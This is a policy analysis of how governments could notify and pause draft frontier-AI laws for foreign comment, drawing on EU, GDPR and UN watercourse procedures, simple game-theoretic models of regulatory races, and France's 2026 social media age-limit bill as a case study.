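National telecoms regulators in the EU must follow a stronger version of the procedure. Under *Directive (EU) 2018/1972* (2018), a regulator sends certain draft decisions to the Commission, the other national regulators and BEREC, the body in which those regulators cooperate. The recipients have one month to comment, a period that cannot be extended.

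Some drafts define a market differently from the Commission's recommended list, or decide whether a company has "significant market power", which exposes it to stricter rules. If the Commission has serious doubts about such a draft, the regulator must wait another two months. The European Commission explains that it can then withdraw its doubts or issue a "veto" that requires the regulator to withdraw the draft. The Commission has less power over most drafts about what a dominant company must do. It can delay them for three months, but the process usually ends with a recommendation. According to a recommendation on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, a regulator that fails to notify may have its decision annulled.

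The Commission rarely vetoes a regulator's decision, but it vetoed two by the Finnish regulator in 2004. In February it rejected a finding that no company dominated the market for international calls, and in October it rejected a finding that TeliaSonera dominated access to mobile networks. In both cases it thought the evidence did not support the conclusion. The Commission could therefore correct decisions for being too lenient as well as for being too strict, which trade procedures do poorly.

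The Commission's veto works because all the regulators apply the same law, so the Commission can say that one has applied it wrongly. Parliaments are unlikely to give a foreign body a similar veto over their statutes. A veto like this would be more useful later, if several countries adopted a common test for which models are dangerous and wanted their regulators to apply it consistently.

### Data protection authorities and their board

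Article 64 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, gives the main role to other regulators instead of the Commission. It applies when a national authority plans certain decisions, such as a list of the data uses that require a risk assessment or the criteria for certifying companies. The steps are:

1. The authority sends its draft to the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit, and may not adopt the draft while the Board considers it.
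2. The Board gives an opinion by simple majority within eight weeks, or 14 if the subject is complex.
3. The authority has two weeks to say whether it will keep or amend its draft.
4. If it refuses to follow the opinion, the Board can take a binding decision, normally by a two-thirds majority.

In September 2018 the Board issued opinions on 22 national lists at once. Together the lists named 260 kinds of data use, and the Board asked for changes to give them common criteria. Its best-known binding decisions, such as the 2021 one that led to a much higher fine for WhatsApp, arose from disputes over individual cases. That suggests authorities usually accept the Board's opinions on general rules, though they may also compromise before the vote.

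The Board can also consider general questions before national practices diverge. In September 2024 the Irish authority asked the Board how privacy law applies to AI models trained on personal data, and the Board answered in December.

Regulators in an AI agreement could copy the first three steps for guidance and testing methods. A joint opinion from the other regulators would be more useful than a dozen separate comments, because the authority would know which objections most of them shared. The binding fourth step needs a common law and a court, which the members would not have.

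### Rivers without a central authority

The 1997 UN Watercourses Convention is a closer model for sovereign states because it imposes a standstill without a central body. Its procedure, set out in Articles 11 to 19, applies when a state plans something, such as a dam, that may significantly harm other states on the same river or lake.

The planning state must notify the others in good time and send its technical data, including any environmental assessment. They have six months to reply, and a state that finds the evaluation especially difficult can have six more. During this period, the planning state may not go ahead without their consent. A state that objects must give documented reasons, and the two sides must then negotiate. If the objecting state requests a further delay when it objects, the planning state must wait up to another six months.

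A state that gave notice of a planned dam on 1 March 2027 could therefore have to wait until about September 2028 to build it. Even then, it would still have general duties to share the river fairly and avoid significant harm. It could start at once if public health or safety made the project extremely urgent, but it would have to formally declare and explain the urgency.

Two provisions address problems that the trade procedures handle poorly. Under Article 18, a state that has good reason to suspect another state is planning a project without notifying it can demand a notification, and the planning state must either send one or explain in writing why it need not. Under Article 16, if a state does not reply to a notification, any compensation it later receives for harm may be reduced by what the planning state spent in the belief that nobody objected.

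The convention's grounds for objection also suit frontier AI better than the EU directive's. A downstream state can object to a project that would harm it, whether or not the project restricts trade. A state could likewise object that a neighbour's weak testing law would let dangerous models into a market they share. Proving that a law would cause significant harm would be much harder than estimating how much water a dam would hold back, so an AI agreement should require only a reasoned account of the risk.

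The UN Watercourses Convention has a discouraging record. The General Assembly adopted it in 1997 by 103 votes to 3, with China, Turkey and Burundi against, but it didn't get the 35 ratifications it needed to enter into force until 2014. It still has around 40 parties. Several powerful upstream states have stayed out, since they would most often have to delay their projects while other states respond.

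A similar treaty between Argentina and Uruguay was tested when Uruguay authorised two pulp mills on their shared river without first completing the required notification and talks. In 2010 the International Court of Justice ruled that Uruguay had broken its procedural duties but had not been shown to have polluted the river unlawfully. The Court let one mill, which had been running since 2007, continue operating, and Argentina received no remedy for the missing notification beyond the ruling itself.

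### Five possible hosts

| Host | Membership | Expertise | Secrecy | Power to propose common rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WTO's TBT Committee | 166 members, including the US, China and the EU | Product rules and trade | Public minutes; members can withhold security information | Recommends good practice; leaves standards to other bodies |
| OECD | Mostly rich democracies, without China | AI policy and definitions | Committees can meet in private | Can adopt recommendations, or binding decisions if members agree |
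| Network of national AI institutes | Ten members at its 2024 launch, including the US and the EU but not China | Testing advanced models | Some institutes already handle sensitive test results | No legal power; can develop shared tests |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Open to countries outside Europe; China did not negotiate it | Human rights law | Parties need not apply it to national security activities | Parties can make recommendations and propose amendments |
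| New G20 or small-group arrangement | Chosen by its founders | Borrowed at first | Set by its founders | Set by its founders |

The WTO has the best membership and a working system. Its committee is also paying more attention to AI. The WTO's *Committee reviews work on transparency, discusses AI, semiconductors, metrology in trade* (2025) reports preparations for talks on critical and emerging technologies. But the committee works under a treaty on goods, its delegates are mostly trade officials, and changing the treaty would require broad agreement among members who rarely reach it.

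The OECD knows less about testing models than the institutes do, but it has more experience of turning national policies into common language. The EU, for example, drew on its definition of an AI system. The OECD's AI principles had 47 adherents by 2024, according to da Fonseca Azevedo, so countries outside the organisation can take part in some of its work. China's absence would be a serious gap if the aim were to include every government with a law on frontier AI.

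Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would give a network of AI institutes far more responsibility. The network would oversee audits of models above a compute threshold and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. An institute that can judge whether a model is dangerous could also say whether a draft law would cover it. But institutes do not usually write laws, and a ministry might see their comments as technical advice it was free to ignore.

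The Council of Europe convention has the advantage of being a treaty on AI. The Council's 46 member states and 11 other states negotiated it, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU were among the first to sign. Its conference of parties can already exchange information about legal developments, so a protocol on draft laws would fit. But the convention focuses on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so it would be poorly suited to arguments about biological weapons or stolen model weights, and its security exception would leave out some important rules.

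A G20 arrangement could include the United States, China and the EU, and Britain, which holds the presidency in 2027, would be an obvious sponsor. But the G20 has no permanent secretariat, and the next presidency may have other priorities, so the G20 would be better suited to announcing a procedure than to keeping its records.

The most practical choice is a new agreement among willing governments. The OECD would host a small secretariat, and the national institutes would read the technical clauses. If the OECD's members did not agree to host the secretariat, one participating government could do its work at first. The agreement could follow the EU procedure on secrecy, in which drafts are normally public but the committee of officials meets in private. The institutes could exchange dangerous test material through a separate channel.

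### Published proposals for earlier consultation

Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, comes close to proposing a notification procedure for AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Trade* (2026), a discussion paper for a parliamentary conference on the WTO. He suggests that WTO members explore stronger notification and consultation for major AI measures with cross-border effects. Different WTO bodies would handle measures on goods and measures on services.

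Benifei's main reason is that different audits, documents and evaluation methods can shut smaller companies out of foreign markets. Developing countries face a similar problem when they lack the staff to deal with several complicated regimes. Benifei also thinks that WTO members are more likely to agree on a process than on the content of AI rules, and insists that the WTO is not an AI regulator.

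Brookings' *Strengthening international cooperation on AI* made an older, broader proposal while the EU AI Act was still a draft. It recommended that governments commit to coordinating before they adopt domestic AI initiatives. They would first make this commitment in individual declarations and might later make a joint one. The report argued that AI policy was easier to align because it was new everywhere, and that conflicting rules could force companies to build different versions of a model for different markets.

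The argument about timing is weaker now that the EU, California and South Korea have laws in force. It still applies to licensing and mandatory audits, which most governments have not yet made law. Brookings also recommended extending trade rules on international standards to services, starting with agreements between two countries or among a small group. That would help with hosted models, which the TBT Agreement probably does not cover.

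Da Fonseca Azevedo prefers to see what the WTO's existing tools can do first, because new WTO rules would need a consensus that does not exist, and adding them before finding the gaps would further complicate AI governance. This is a good argument for sending draft AI regulations to the TBT Committee now, but it is less persuasive against a separate agreement because some of the gaps are already clear.

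Neither Benifei nor Brookings proposes a standstill. The more ambitious treaty proposals include ways to stop or limit AI development, but these apply to models rather than draft laws. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for example, would start with the United States and China monitoring AI developments and sharing information. Other countries could join later using standardised reports, and binding limits would follow. Members of a notification agreement could likewise share draft laws for a year or two before committing to a standstill.

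### Would the largest powers join?

**The United States** would get early notice of foreign laws that bind its developers. It is used to the commenting side of such a procedure, because it has complained about other countries' digital rules far more often than it has had to defend its own. But it did not sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026, and it has blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body for years. Faveri and colleagues expect its tariffs to strain the alliances that cooperation on AI depends on. An administration that sees frontier AI as a contest with China would also be reluctant to let Beijing comment on its drafts.

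US federalism limits how Congress could impose a standstill on the states. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot forbid a state legislature from passing a law. Congress therefore probably could not order California to wait before voting, but it could provide that a new state AI law places no duties on developers until a standstill has ended.

California could also cooperate informally. It has linked its carbon market with Québec's since 2014, and the two governments have agreed to consult each other about changes to their programmes. The Trump administration challenged the arrangement, but a federal court rejected its case in 2020. A non-binding promise to send draft AI laws abroad would probably be even safer from legal challenge, because it would leave the legislature free to act.

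**China** would gain a formal chance to object to rules that exclude its suppliers, as it already does at the WTO. Its regulators also have some experience of changing AI rules after consultation. They published a draft of the Interim Measures in April 2023, took comments for a month and issued a softer version in July. But China's AI rules also control political content, and it would not want foreign governments to discuss that. Its vote against the Watercourses Convention suggests that it would resist a duty to wait for other countries, although a dam on its own territory is very different from an AI law.

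**The EU** would find the procedure familiar and has already sent the AI Act to the WTO. It would also like other countries to read its law before writing theirs. But the Parliament and Council often change a proposal over several years, and neither would want to reopen a hard-won compromise because of foreign comments. A standstill could also delay the Commission when it adjusts the AI Act's compute threshold. The EU would probably accept a standstill if notification came early and urgent changes were exempt.

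The EU therefore seems the most likely of the three to accept a full standstill. China might agree to notify drafts but not to delay adopting them. The present US administration would probably join neither arrangement, though it might exchange drafts with close allies.

A two-level agreement would allow for these differences. Governments at the first level would notify their draft laws and comment on those of others, while governments at the second level would also observe the standstill. Only second-level members could extend another member's standstill, because their own laws could be delayed in the same way. This would give China or the United States a reason to join the second level while letting them take part at the first in the meantime.

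### Starting with a smaller group

Suppose Britain, Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea began without any of the three. South Korea has a frontier law and Britain is considering a bill, so they would soon have drafts to exchange. The five could agree on one incident form and a common list of definitions, and share the cost of translating foreign bills.

They could also comment jointly on laws made elsewhere. They would need no promise from California or the EU, because bills in Sacramento and proposals in Brussels are public. A single letter from five governments, with replacement wording, would probably get more attention than five separate letters.

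The group would have little power over companies, most of which are based in the United States or China. A developer might adopt a common form to save work, but it could delay releasing a model in five medium-sized markets rather than accept an expensive requirement. The group also could not delay laws in countries outside it. If the EU joined, the combined market would be too large for most developers to give up, and members would have more influence over the forms and tests companies use elsewhere.

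Small digital agreements have attracted new members before. In 2020, Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, which includes cooperation on AI. South Korea joined in 2024, and China has applied. A notification group could start the same way, with a short text and a clause that lets any government join if it accepts the existing duties.

The WTO would still have a role. When members make an agreement about technical regulations that may significantly affect trade, Article 10.7 of the TBT Agreement requires at least one of them to notify the other WTO members. The article also encourages them to discuss letting other members take part. The founders could send this notice even if their agreement mostly concerned services, and use it to invite the United States, China and the EU to read the first drafts.

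## Whether the procedure would reduce races and inconsistency

Whether a pause is worthwhile depends on why the members' rules differ. Two governments' rules may differ by accident, because each prefers its own approach, or because each hopes to attract developers with lighter duties. Three simple games between two states show what a pause does in each case. The numbers are illustrative, and a higher number means a better result for that government.

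| Situation | If the rules match | If the rules differ |
|---|---|---|
| Both states only want to match | 4 each | 1 each |
| Each state prefers its own template | 4 to the state whose template it is, 3 to the other | 1 each |
| Each state gains by being laxer | 3 each if both are strict, 2 each if both are lax | 4 to the lax state, 1 to the strict one |

### When both states only want to match

Suppose two governments are each designing an incident form and could use either of two templates. Each government's payoff is 4 if their templates match and 1 if they don't. If they choose without knowing each other's choice, they match half the time, so each can expect 2.5. If one sends its draft and the other copies it, both get 4. Notice therefore raises each government's expected payoff by 1.5, before subtracting any loss from delay. If the pause reduces each payoff by 0.5, each government still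 gains 1, but if it reduces each payoff by 2, both would do better by guessing.

Governments seldom choose without knowing what others plan, though. California's bills are public, and New York copied much of California's text without an agreement to exchange drafts. If two states would match nine times in ten anyway, each can already expect a payoff of 3.7, and advance notice adds at most 0.3. Notice adds more when drafts are hard to find or read, as agency rules and foreign-language texts often are. The European Commission values the EU procedure partly because it lets governments borrow each other's solutions in new fields such as digital services.

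The pause matters here only if both governments are drafting at the same time, since a state that starts a year later can copy the finished law. If both drafts are ready in the same month, the governments need time to compare them. They also need a rule about which one changes its draft, because otherwise each could switch to the other's template and the two would still not match. The simplest rule is that the state that notified later adapts.

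### When each state prefers its own template

Now suppose that one state wants developers to get a licence before release, and the other wants them to publish a safety framework. Each gets a payoff of 4 if both adopt its own model, 3 if both adopt the other's, and 1 if they differ. Once one state has legislated, the other does better by following (3) than by insisting on its own model (1). Each therefore has a reason to race to legislate first.

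A three-month standstill doesn't remove the advantage of moving first. If one state notifies on 1 March and the other on 1 April, they can adopt their laws on about 1 June and 1 July. The later state still does better by following the earlier one, so the governments would race to notify instead.

The race lowers the two countries' average result if both sometimes adopt their own models before either can react. If that never happens and each has an even chance of winning, each can expect 3.5. If it happens in one race out of five, the expected result falls to 3 (four-fifths of 3.5 plus a fifth of 1), and hasty drafting may lower it further.

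A pause helps only if it removes the gain from moving first. An agreement could treat drafts on the same subject as simultaneous if governments notified them within three months of each other, and hold them all until the last standstill ended while the governments negotiated a common text. The agreement would need to limit the total wait, or a state could notify a rival draft just to delay its neighbour's. If the negotiators drew lots between the two templates, each state would have an expected payoff of 3.5 with no risk of a mismatch. Few legislatures would accept a lottery, but they might accept a trade that combines one state's definition of an incident with the other's reporting deadline.

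### When each state gains by being laxer

Two states might each get a payoff of 3 if both regulate AI strictly and 2 if both are lax. If only one is lax, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each state therefore gains 1 by being lax, whatever the other does, and both end up with 2 even though both would prefer 3. Showing each other their draft laws and waiting three months doesn't change these payoffs, so with a pause alone, each state still does better by being lax.

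A penalty worth more than 1, such as foreign regulators refusing to accept the lax state's audits, would make strictness the better choice. A right to respond before a weaker rule takes effect could do the same. Suppose a state notifies the repeal of a testing duty, and its neighbour threatens to repeal its own duty on the same day. The state can no longer get 4. It gets 3 if both duties stay and 2 if both are repealed, so it should withdraw the repeal. This works only if the state has to notify repeals and believes that its neighbour would carry out the threat even though doing so would make the neighbour's own public less safe.

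A country probably gains less from lax rules on frontier AI than from lax rules on factories, because it can't exempt developers from other markets' rules. The EU's duties, for example, apply to models on the EU market wherever the developer has its offices, so a developer that moves to a laxer country must still comply to sell in the EU. The laxer country may nonetheless attract jobs and data centres.

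### Repeals, weaker rules and inaction

The EU and WTO procedures would reveal little of this loosening anyway, because both mainly review new burdens on trade.

| What a government does | EU procedure | WTO procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a duty | Must notify; others can object to a barrier | Must notify if the effect on trade may be significant and no international standard covers the rule |
| Rewrites a duty in a weaker form | Must usually notify, but others have few grounds to object | Same conditions, though increases in imports also count |
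| Repeals a duty and puts nothing in its place | Probably need not notify | Doubtful |
| Drops a bill, lets a duty expire or stops enforcing it | Nothing to notify | Nothing to notify |

The EU directive applies to the text of a specification, requirement or rule on services that a government intends to enact. A bill that only deletes a testing duty contains no such text. In its guide to the directive, the European Commission describes two checks against regulating too much. Its main concern with online services is blanket national rules that also bind providers in other member states, and it checks drafts for needless or excessive costs to companies.

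A bare repeal doesn't fit the TBT Agreement's definition of a technical regulation either, since it lays down no product characteristics or production methods. Article 2.3 favours loosening. It forbids members to keep a regulation if the reasons for it have gone, or if changed circumstances let them meet its aim in a way that restricts trade less. The agreement doesn't require members to strengthen a rule that has become too weak.

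A duty to notify other states before loosening a rule, which the model definition of a frontier AI rule already includes, would give them time to respond. The government would also have to explain the change while its own legislators and safety researchers could still object. The main argument against the duty is that legislatures may hesitate to try a strict rule if they can't retreat from it quickly. A regulator that finds its 24-hour reporting deadline produces hurried, useless reports should be able to extend it to 72 hours without waiting three months.

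The agreement could limit this problem by requiring governments to give notice whenever they loosen a rule, but to pause, perhaps for 30 days, only when they remove a testing, security or reporting duty altogether. It should treat an expiry date as a repeal and require notice before the duty lapses. To address inaction, each member could publish a yearly list of the duties it has in force, those it is not enforcing and the bills it has dropped. Governments would not admit to dropping a bill to please a developer, but other members could ask about specific gaps in the lists, such as four years in a row without a testing duty.

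Requiring governments to notify changes that loosen their AI laws would be worth including because it would take little effort. It would probably prevent careless or quiet loosening more often than deliberate loosening to attract developers, because a government that wants laxer rules can notify the change, wait out the standstill period and go ahead.

### France's age limits for social media

Age limits for social media are a recent test of these arguments, because several EU governments have been writing similar laws for the same few companies. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, already covers much of the subject and leaves member states little room to add duties for platforms.

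France had this problem in 2023 with a law that required platforms to check users' ages and refuse children under 15. The law never took effect. The French Senate says this was because the Commission objected after France notified the text. But Alexandre Portier, a deputy, told colleagues in 2026 that the government had not notified it.

The European Commission published guidelines on protecting minors in summer 2025, and French legislators concluded that they could now set a minimum age. In January 2026 the National Assembly voted to ban all under-15s from social media. In March the Senate limited the ban to networks that a minister had listed as harmful and required parental consent for the others. France notified the Senate's version on 9 April, according to the Commission's *Právní předpisy zaměřené na ochranu nezletilých před riziky* (2026), the Czech version of the TRIS entry.

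Three weeks later, the European Commission sent France ten sets of questions and gave it two weeks to answer. Its *Demande d'informations complémentaires de la Commission* (2026) asks, for example, whether the bill would bind providers in other member states, how the minister would choose networks for the list, and how platforms would check that a consenting adult was the child's parent. On 7 July, three days before the standstill was due to end, the Commission issued a detailed opinion, which extended the standstill to 10 August.

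*Rapport fait au nom de la commission mixte paritaire* (Miller and Morin-Desailly, 2026) records how deputies and senators then settled the final text in a joint committee. According to Catherine Morin-Desailly, the Senate's rapporteur, the detailed opinion objected only to the powers of Arcom, the French media regulator, which the Commission thought duplicated existing law. The list of harmful networks drew only ordinary comments. Yet after talks with Commission officials, the rapporteurs dropped the list and returned to a general ban.

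Morin-Desailly said that a Commission official mentioned a legal risk without explaining it. In her view, the Commission was planning its own law and did not want detailed national schemes to interfere with it. This is one side's account of a private meeting, but the Commission did propose a law two months later.

The final text placed the ban on children, with no penalty, to avoid a conflict with the DSA. It also did not expressly require platforms to check ages. *EU-Kommission bremst Macron* (Meineck, 2026) reports that the Commission had warned it would consider any platform duties beyond the DSA incompatible with EU law.

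La France insoumise's *Recours au Conseil constitutionnel sur la proposition de loi* (2026) records that both chambers passed the bill on 21 July. The extended standstill ended 20 days later. France may not have broken the standstill, because a parliamentary vote does not necessarily count as adoption. The president still had to sign the law, and he could not do so until the Constitutional Council had ruled on the party's challenge.

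The Council struck down the ban on 14 August, four days after the standstill ended. According to Xinhua's *Le Conseil constitutionnel français censure l'interdiction des réseaux sociaux* (2026), the Council found the ban too general because the law did not distinguish between platforms by their features, content or risks. It also found too few privacy safeguards for the age checks that all users would face.

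The Senate's list would have met at least part of the first objection. France's Council of State had warned Parliament that a general ban might be disproportionate. An unsigned public submission to the Commission, *Contribution relative à la notification 2026/0185/FR (France)*, argued similarly and suggested a limited list of harmful services as a less restrictive alternative. The Senate's version might still have failed over privacy. Stanciuc (2026), in *Macron asks Brussels for an under-15s social media ban*, points out that an EU-wide ban would face the same problem.

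The comments on the list could not extend the standstill, but they led France to change the central article of its bill, and comments may also have led Italy to change parts of its AI bill. France's change made its law more vulnerable. Foreign reviewers look for conflicts with common rules and with their own interests, and nobody in the EU procedure is responsible for checking a draft against the notifying state's constitution. An AI agreement should therefore let a state reject a comment for constitutional reasons without losing any rights under the agreement.

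### The advantage of notifying early

France notified a revised bill on 14 September. The European Commission's *Détails de la notification* describes a ban on under-15s using networks with specified risky features, though parents could lift the ban from the age of 13. The standstill runs until 15 December, unless an objection extends it.

Three days after France's notification, the Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act. Xinhua's *EU proposes social media ban for children under 13* (2026) reports that it would bar children under 13 from social media and limit those between 13 and 15 to restricted accounts under a parent's account, for up to an hour a day. It would also switch off AI companions and chatbots by default for minors. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree to it, according to Smalley's *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements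 into law* (2026).

On 29 October the Commission blocked an Austrian draft that would have banned under-14s from social media. It said it wanted no more national bans before the EU had a common law, according to The New Indian Express' *EU hits pause on country-level social media bans for children* (2026). InternetUA's *ЗМІ* (2026), citing German press reports, says the freeze lasts a year and that Poland and Belgium had also submitted drafts. Italy, France and Greece could go ahead because they had notified their drafts before the Commission made its proposal.

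| Government | Proposed rule | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| France | No under-15s on networks with risky features; parents can allow it from 13 | May proceed once the standstill ends |
| Greece | No under-15s | May proceed; planned start on 1 January 2027 |
| Austria | No under-14s | On hold for a year |
| EU | No under-13s; restricted accounts from 13 to 15 | Before the Parliament and Council |

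The Commission thus rewarded governments for notifying early. France's revised draft arrived three days before the proposal, and the press was already reporting the proposal's date by 15 September (Scott 2026, *Von der Leyen Moves to Lock Down Social Media for Under-15s*). France may have hurried for other reasons, since it had lost its first bill a month earlier and President Macron had promised a ban for the new school year. But the next time the Commission plans a law, ministries will have good reason to notify whatever drafts they have before the proposal comes out. The Commission might have been able to freeze the French draft too, because its three months for imposing the longer wait had barely begun.

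Governments had other reasons to hurry. In March, a French advisory body had said that France was about to become the first EU member state with such a ban (Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, *Protection des mineurs en ligne par le contrôle de l'âge*, 2026). Even after the freeze, InternetUA reported that Germany's family minister did not intend to wait for the EU and that the government hoped to approve its own reform by the end of the year.

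The rules have partly converged. Both the new French bill and the EU proposal require a parent's involvement for children between 13 and 15. Euractiv's *La France opte pour des restrictions moins strictes sur les réseaux sociaux* (2026) describes the French bill as a move away from a general ban. But the Senate's version had already included parental consent, and the Commission's expert panel had recommended a graduated approach. Shared advice and the Constitutional Council's ruling may therefore explain the similarity better than the notification procedure does.

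Other governments have chosen different rules. Yon Courtin (2026), a French member of the European Parliament, wrote in March of a legislative traffic jam, citing a Portuguese bill that would require parental consent up to the age of 16. CCIA Europe (2026) also warned of inconsistent rules across the EU in its July comments on the French bill. Where governments did hold back or change their plans, the Commission was backed by the DSA, a planned EU-wide law and the power to freeze drafts. Members of a frontier AI agreement would start with none of these, so comments alone would probably produce less convergence.

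### Whether review deters safety rules

Review by trading partners may prevent good safety laws from being proposed. If a ministry knows that foreign governments will check its draft for costs to their companies, it may remove the strictest clauses before sending it, and nobody outside the ministry would know. Companies and trade ministries mostly ask for less regulation, so over many drafts the pressure adds up in favor of weaker laws.

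France's experience supports parts of this argument. Its joint committee met 16 weeks after the Senate's vote, and Portier said Parliament had been obliged to wait for the Commission's reply. Morin-Desailly called the resulting text minimalist, with fairly limited legal force. Laure Miller, the Assembly's rapporteur, said that changing a comma or adding an exception could make the text incompatible with EU law. A large finance ministry can cope with these demands, but a country with three officials working on AI might drop a proposed duty rather than answer ten sets of questions about it in two weeks.

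Austria is worse off, because it may have neither a national nor an EU law for a year or longer. The Commission was also preparing its own law while it reviewed the national drafts, so it had an interest in keeping those drafts modest.

However, the review did not make governments give up their plans. France returned with a new bill a month after losing its old one, and Greece and Italy kept their plans. This evidence would not include laws that governments were deterred from drafting, but the traffic jam that Yon Courtin describes suggests that there were few of them in this field.

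Much of the resistance also came from existing EU law and would have surfaced without notification. The Court of Justice's June ruling on age checks for pornographic websites already limited what France could require of platforms based in other member states (summarised in Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance*, 2026). If France had skipped notification, platforms could have raised these conflicts in court after the law took effect, when families and schools were already relying on it.

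The Commission also proposed strict rules of its own. Xinhua reports that its proposal would require very large platforms to prove that their services are safe for children and to submit compliance plans to independent auditors before launching relevant features. Fines could reach 6% of worldwide turnover. If the EU adopts the proposal, it may protect children more strongly than France could lawfully have done alone.

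Whether the procedure deters governments from passing AI laws probably depends mostly on the reviewer's powers. Comments and a pause of three or four months are unlikely to stop a determined government, especially if other states can also object that a draft is too weak. A reviewer that can delay a draft for a year while writing a rival law is much more likely to deter national legislation. A frontier AI agreement should leave out that power and allow only the short extension for talks.

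### Copying a mistake

Even successful coordination can do harm if governments agree on a bad rule. Suppose every member copies a threshold of 10^26 training operations, and better algorithms then let developers build equally dangerous models with a fifth of the computing power. None of the members' laws would cover those models. If one member had used a lower threshold or tested capabilities directly, its regulator might have noticed the problem and warned the others.

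Different testing rules can make it less likely that every state misses the same hazard. Suppose any rule has a 30% chance of missing a serious hazard. If two states share one rule, there is a 30% chance that both miss it. If they write separate rules whose errors are independent, the chance that both miss it falls to 9%, but the chance that at least one does rises to 51%.

Which of these figures matters depends on what developers do after a model fails a test. If a developer fixes the model everywhere once one state finds the hazard, two different rules are safer than one. If it releases the model unchanged in the state where it passed, people there remain exposed, and a single rule is safer. Variety would also help less than the calculation suggests, because ministries read the same research and copy each other's drafts, so their errors would not be independent.

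The debate over age limits shows how governments learn from differences between countries' laws. French legislators used Australia's ban as evidence, and Miller argued that Australian children had moved to networks missing from the country's official list. Others said children used make-up to fool software that estimates age from a face. Miller said the Commission had rejected such estimates in favour of more reliable checks. If every country had waited for a common rule, legislators would have had no Australian experience to discuss. A standstill on Austria's ban for under-14s also removes a possible comparison with Greece's ban for under-15s.

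But governments can learn much less from differences in frontier AI rules if the harm is rare. Two states with different tests for biological risk may both go ten years without an attack, and neither will know whose test was better. They can still compare how many dangerous capabilities each test found and how much it cost. Governments learn almost nothing useful from three incident-reporting forms that differ by accident.

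States should match their forms and basic definitions early, since errors in these are fairly easy to notice and correct. They should be slower to agree on thresholds and tests. When they adopt a common text, it should expire after perhaps two years unless they renew it, and a state should be free to depart from it if it explains why and publishes its results. Some inconsistency would remain, but a developer could use one incident form while regulators still compared two ways of testing a model.

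### Effects on the race among developers

The procedure would bind only governments, so it could make two states' laws more alike, for example by giving them identical reporting forms, without slowing any developer down. The social media cases are not evidence that it would slow developers, since an age limit has little to do with how soon a company releases a new product.

Developers may face a similar choice to states that compete through lax rules. If two developers both test their models thoroughly, both may be better off than if neither does, but either can gain by skipping tests and releasing first. A pause on a draft law does not change this choice, though a testing law can if it covers both developers and its penalty exceeds the gain from releasing early.

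Notification could therefore slow this race only by helping such laws to spread. Suppose two leading developers are based in different countries, and the pressure to skip tests eases only when both countries require them. One country has a testing law ready that will last for two years. Without notification, there is a 40% chance that the other country adopts a matching duty covering the same two years, so both developers must test for an expected 9.6 months. If a standstill delays the first law by three months and leaves it only 21 months to run, the chance of a matching duty has to rise to about 46% to keep that expected time the same.

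An increase of that size is plausible if the second government is already drafting a law and would otherwise choose a different test. It is much less likely if that government sees testing as a handicap in competing with the first. In that case, the standstill would only give the developers three more months without a testing duty.
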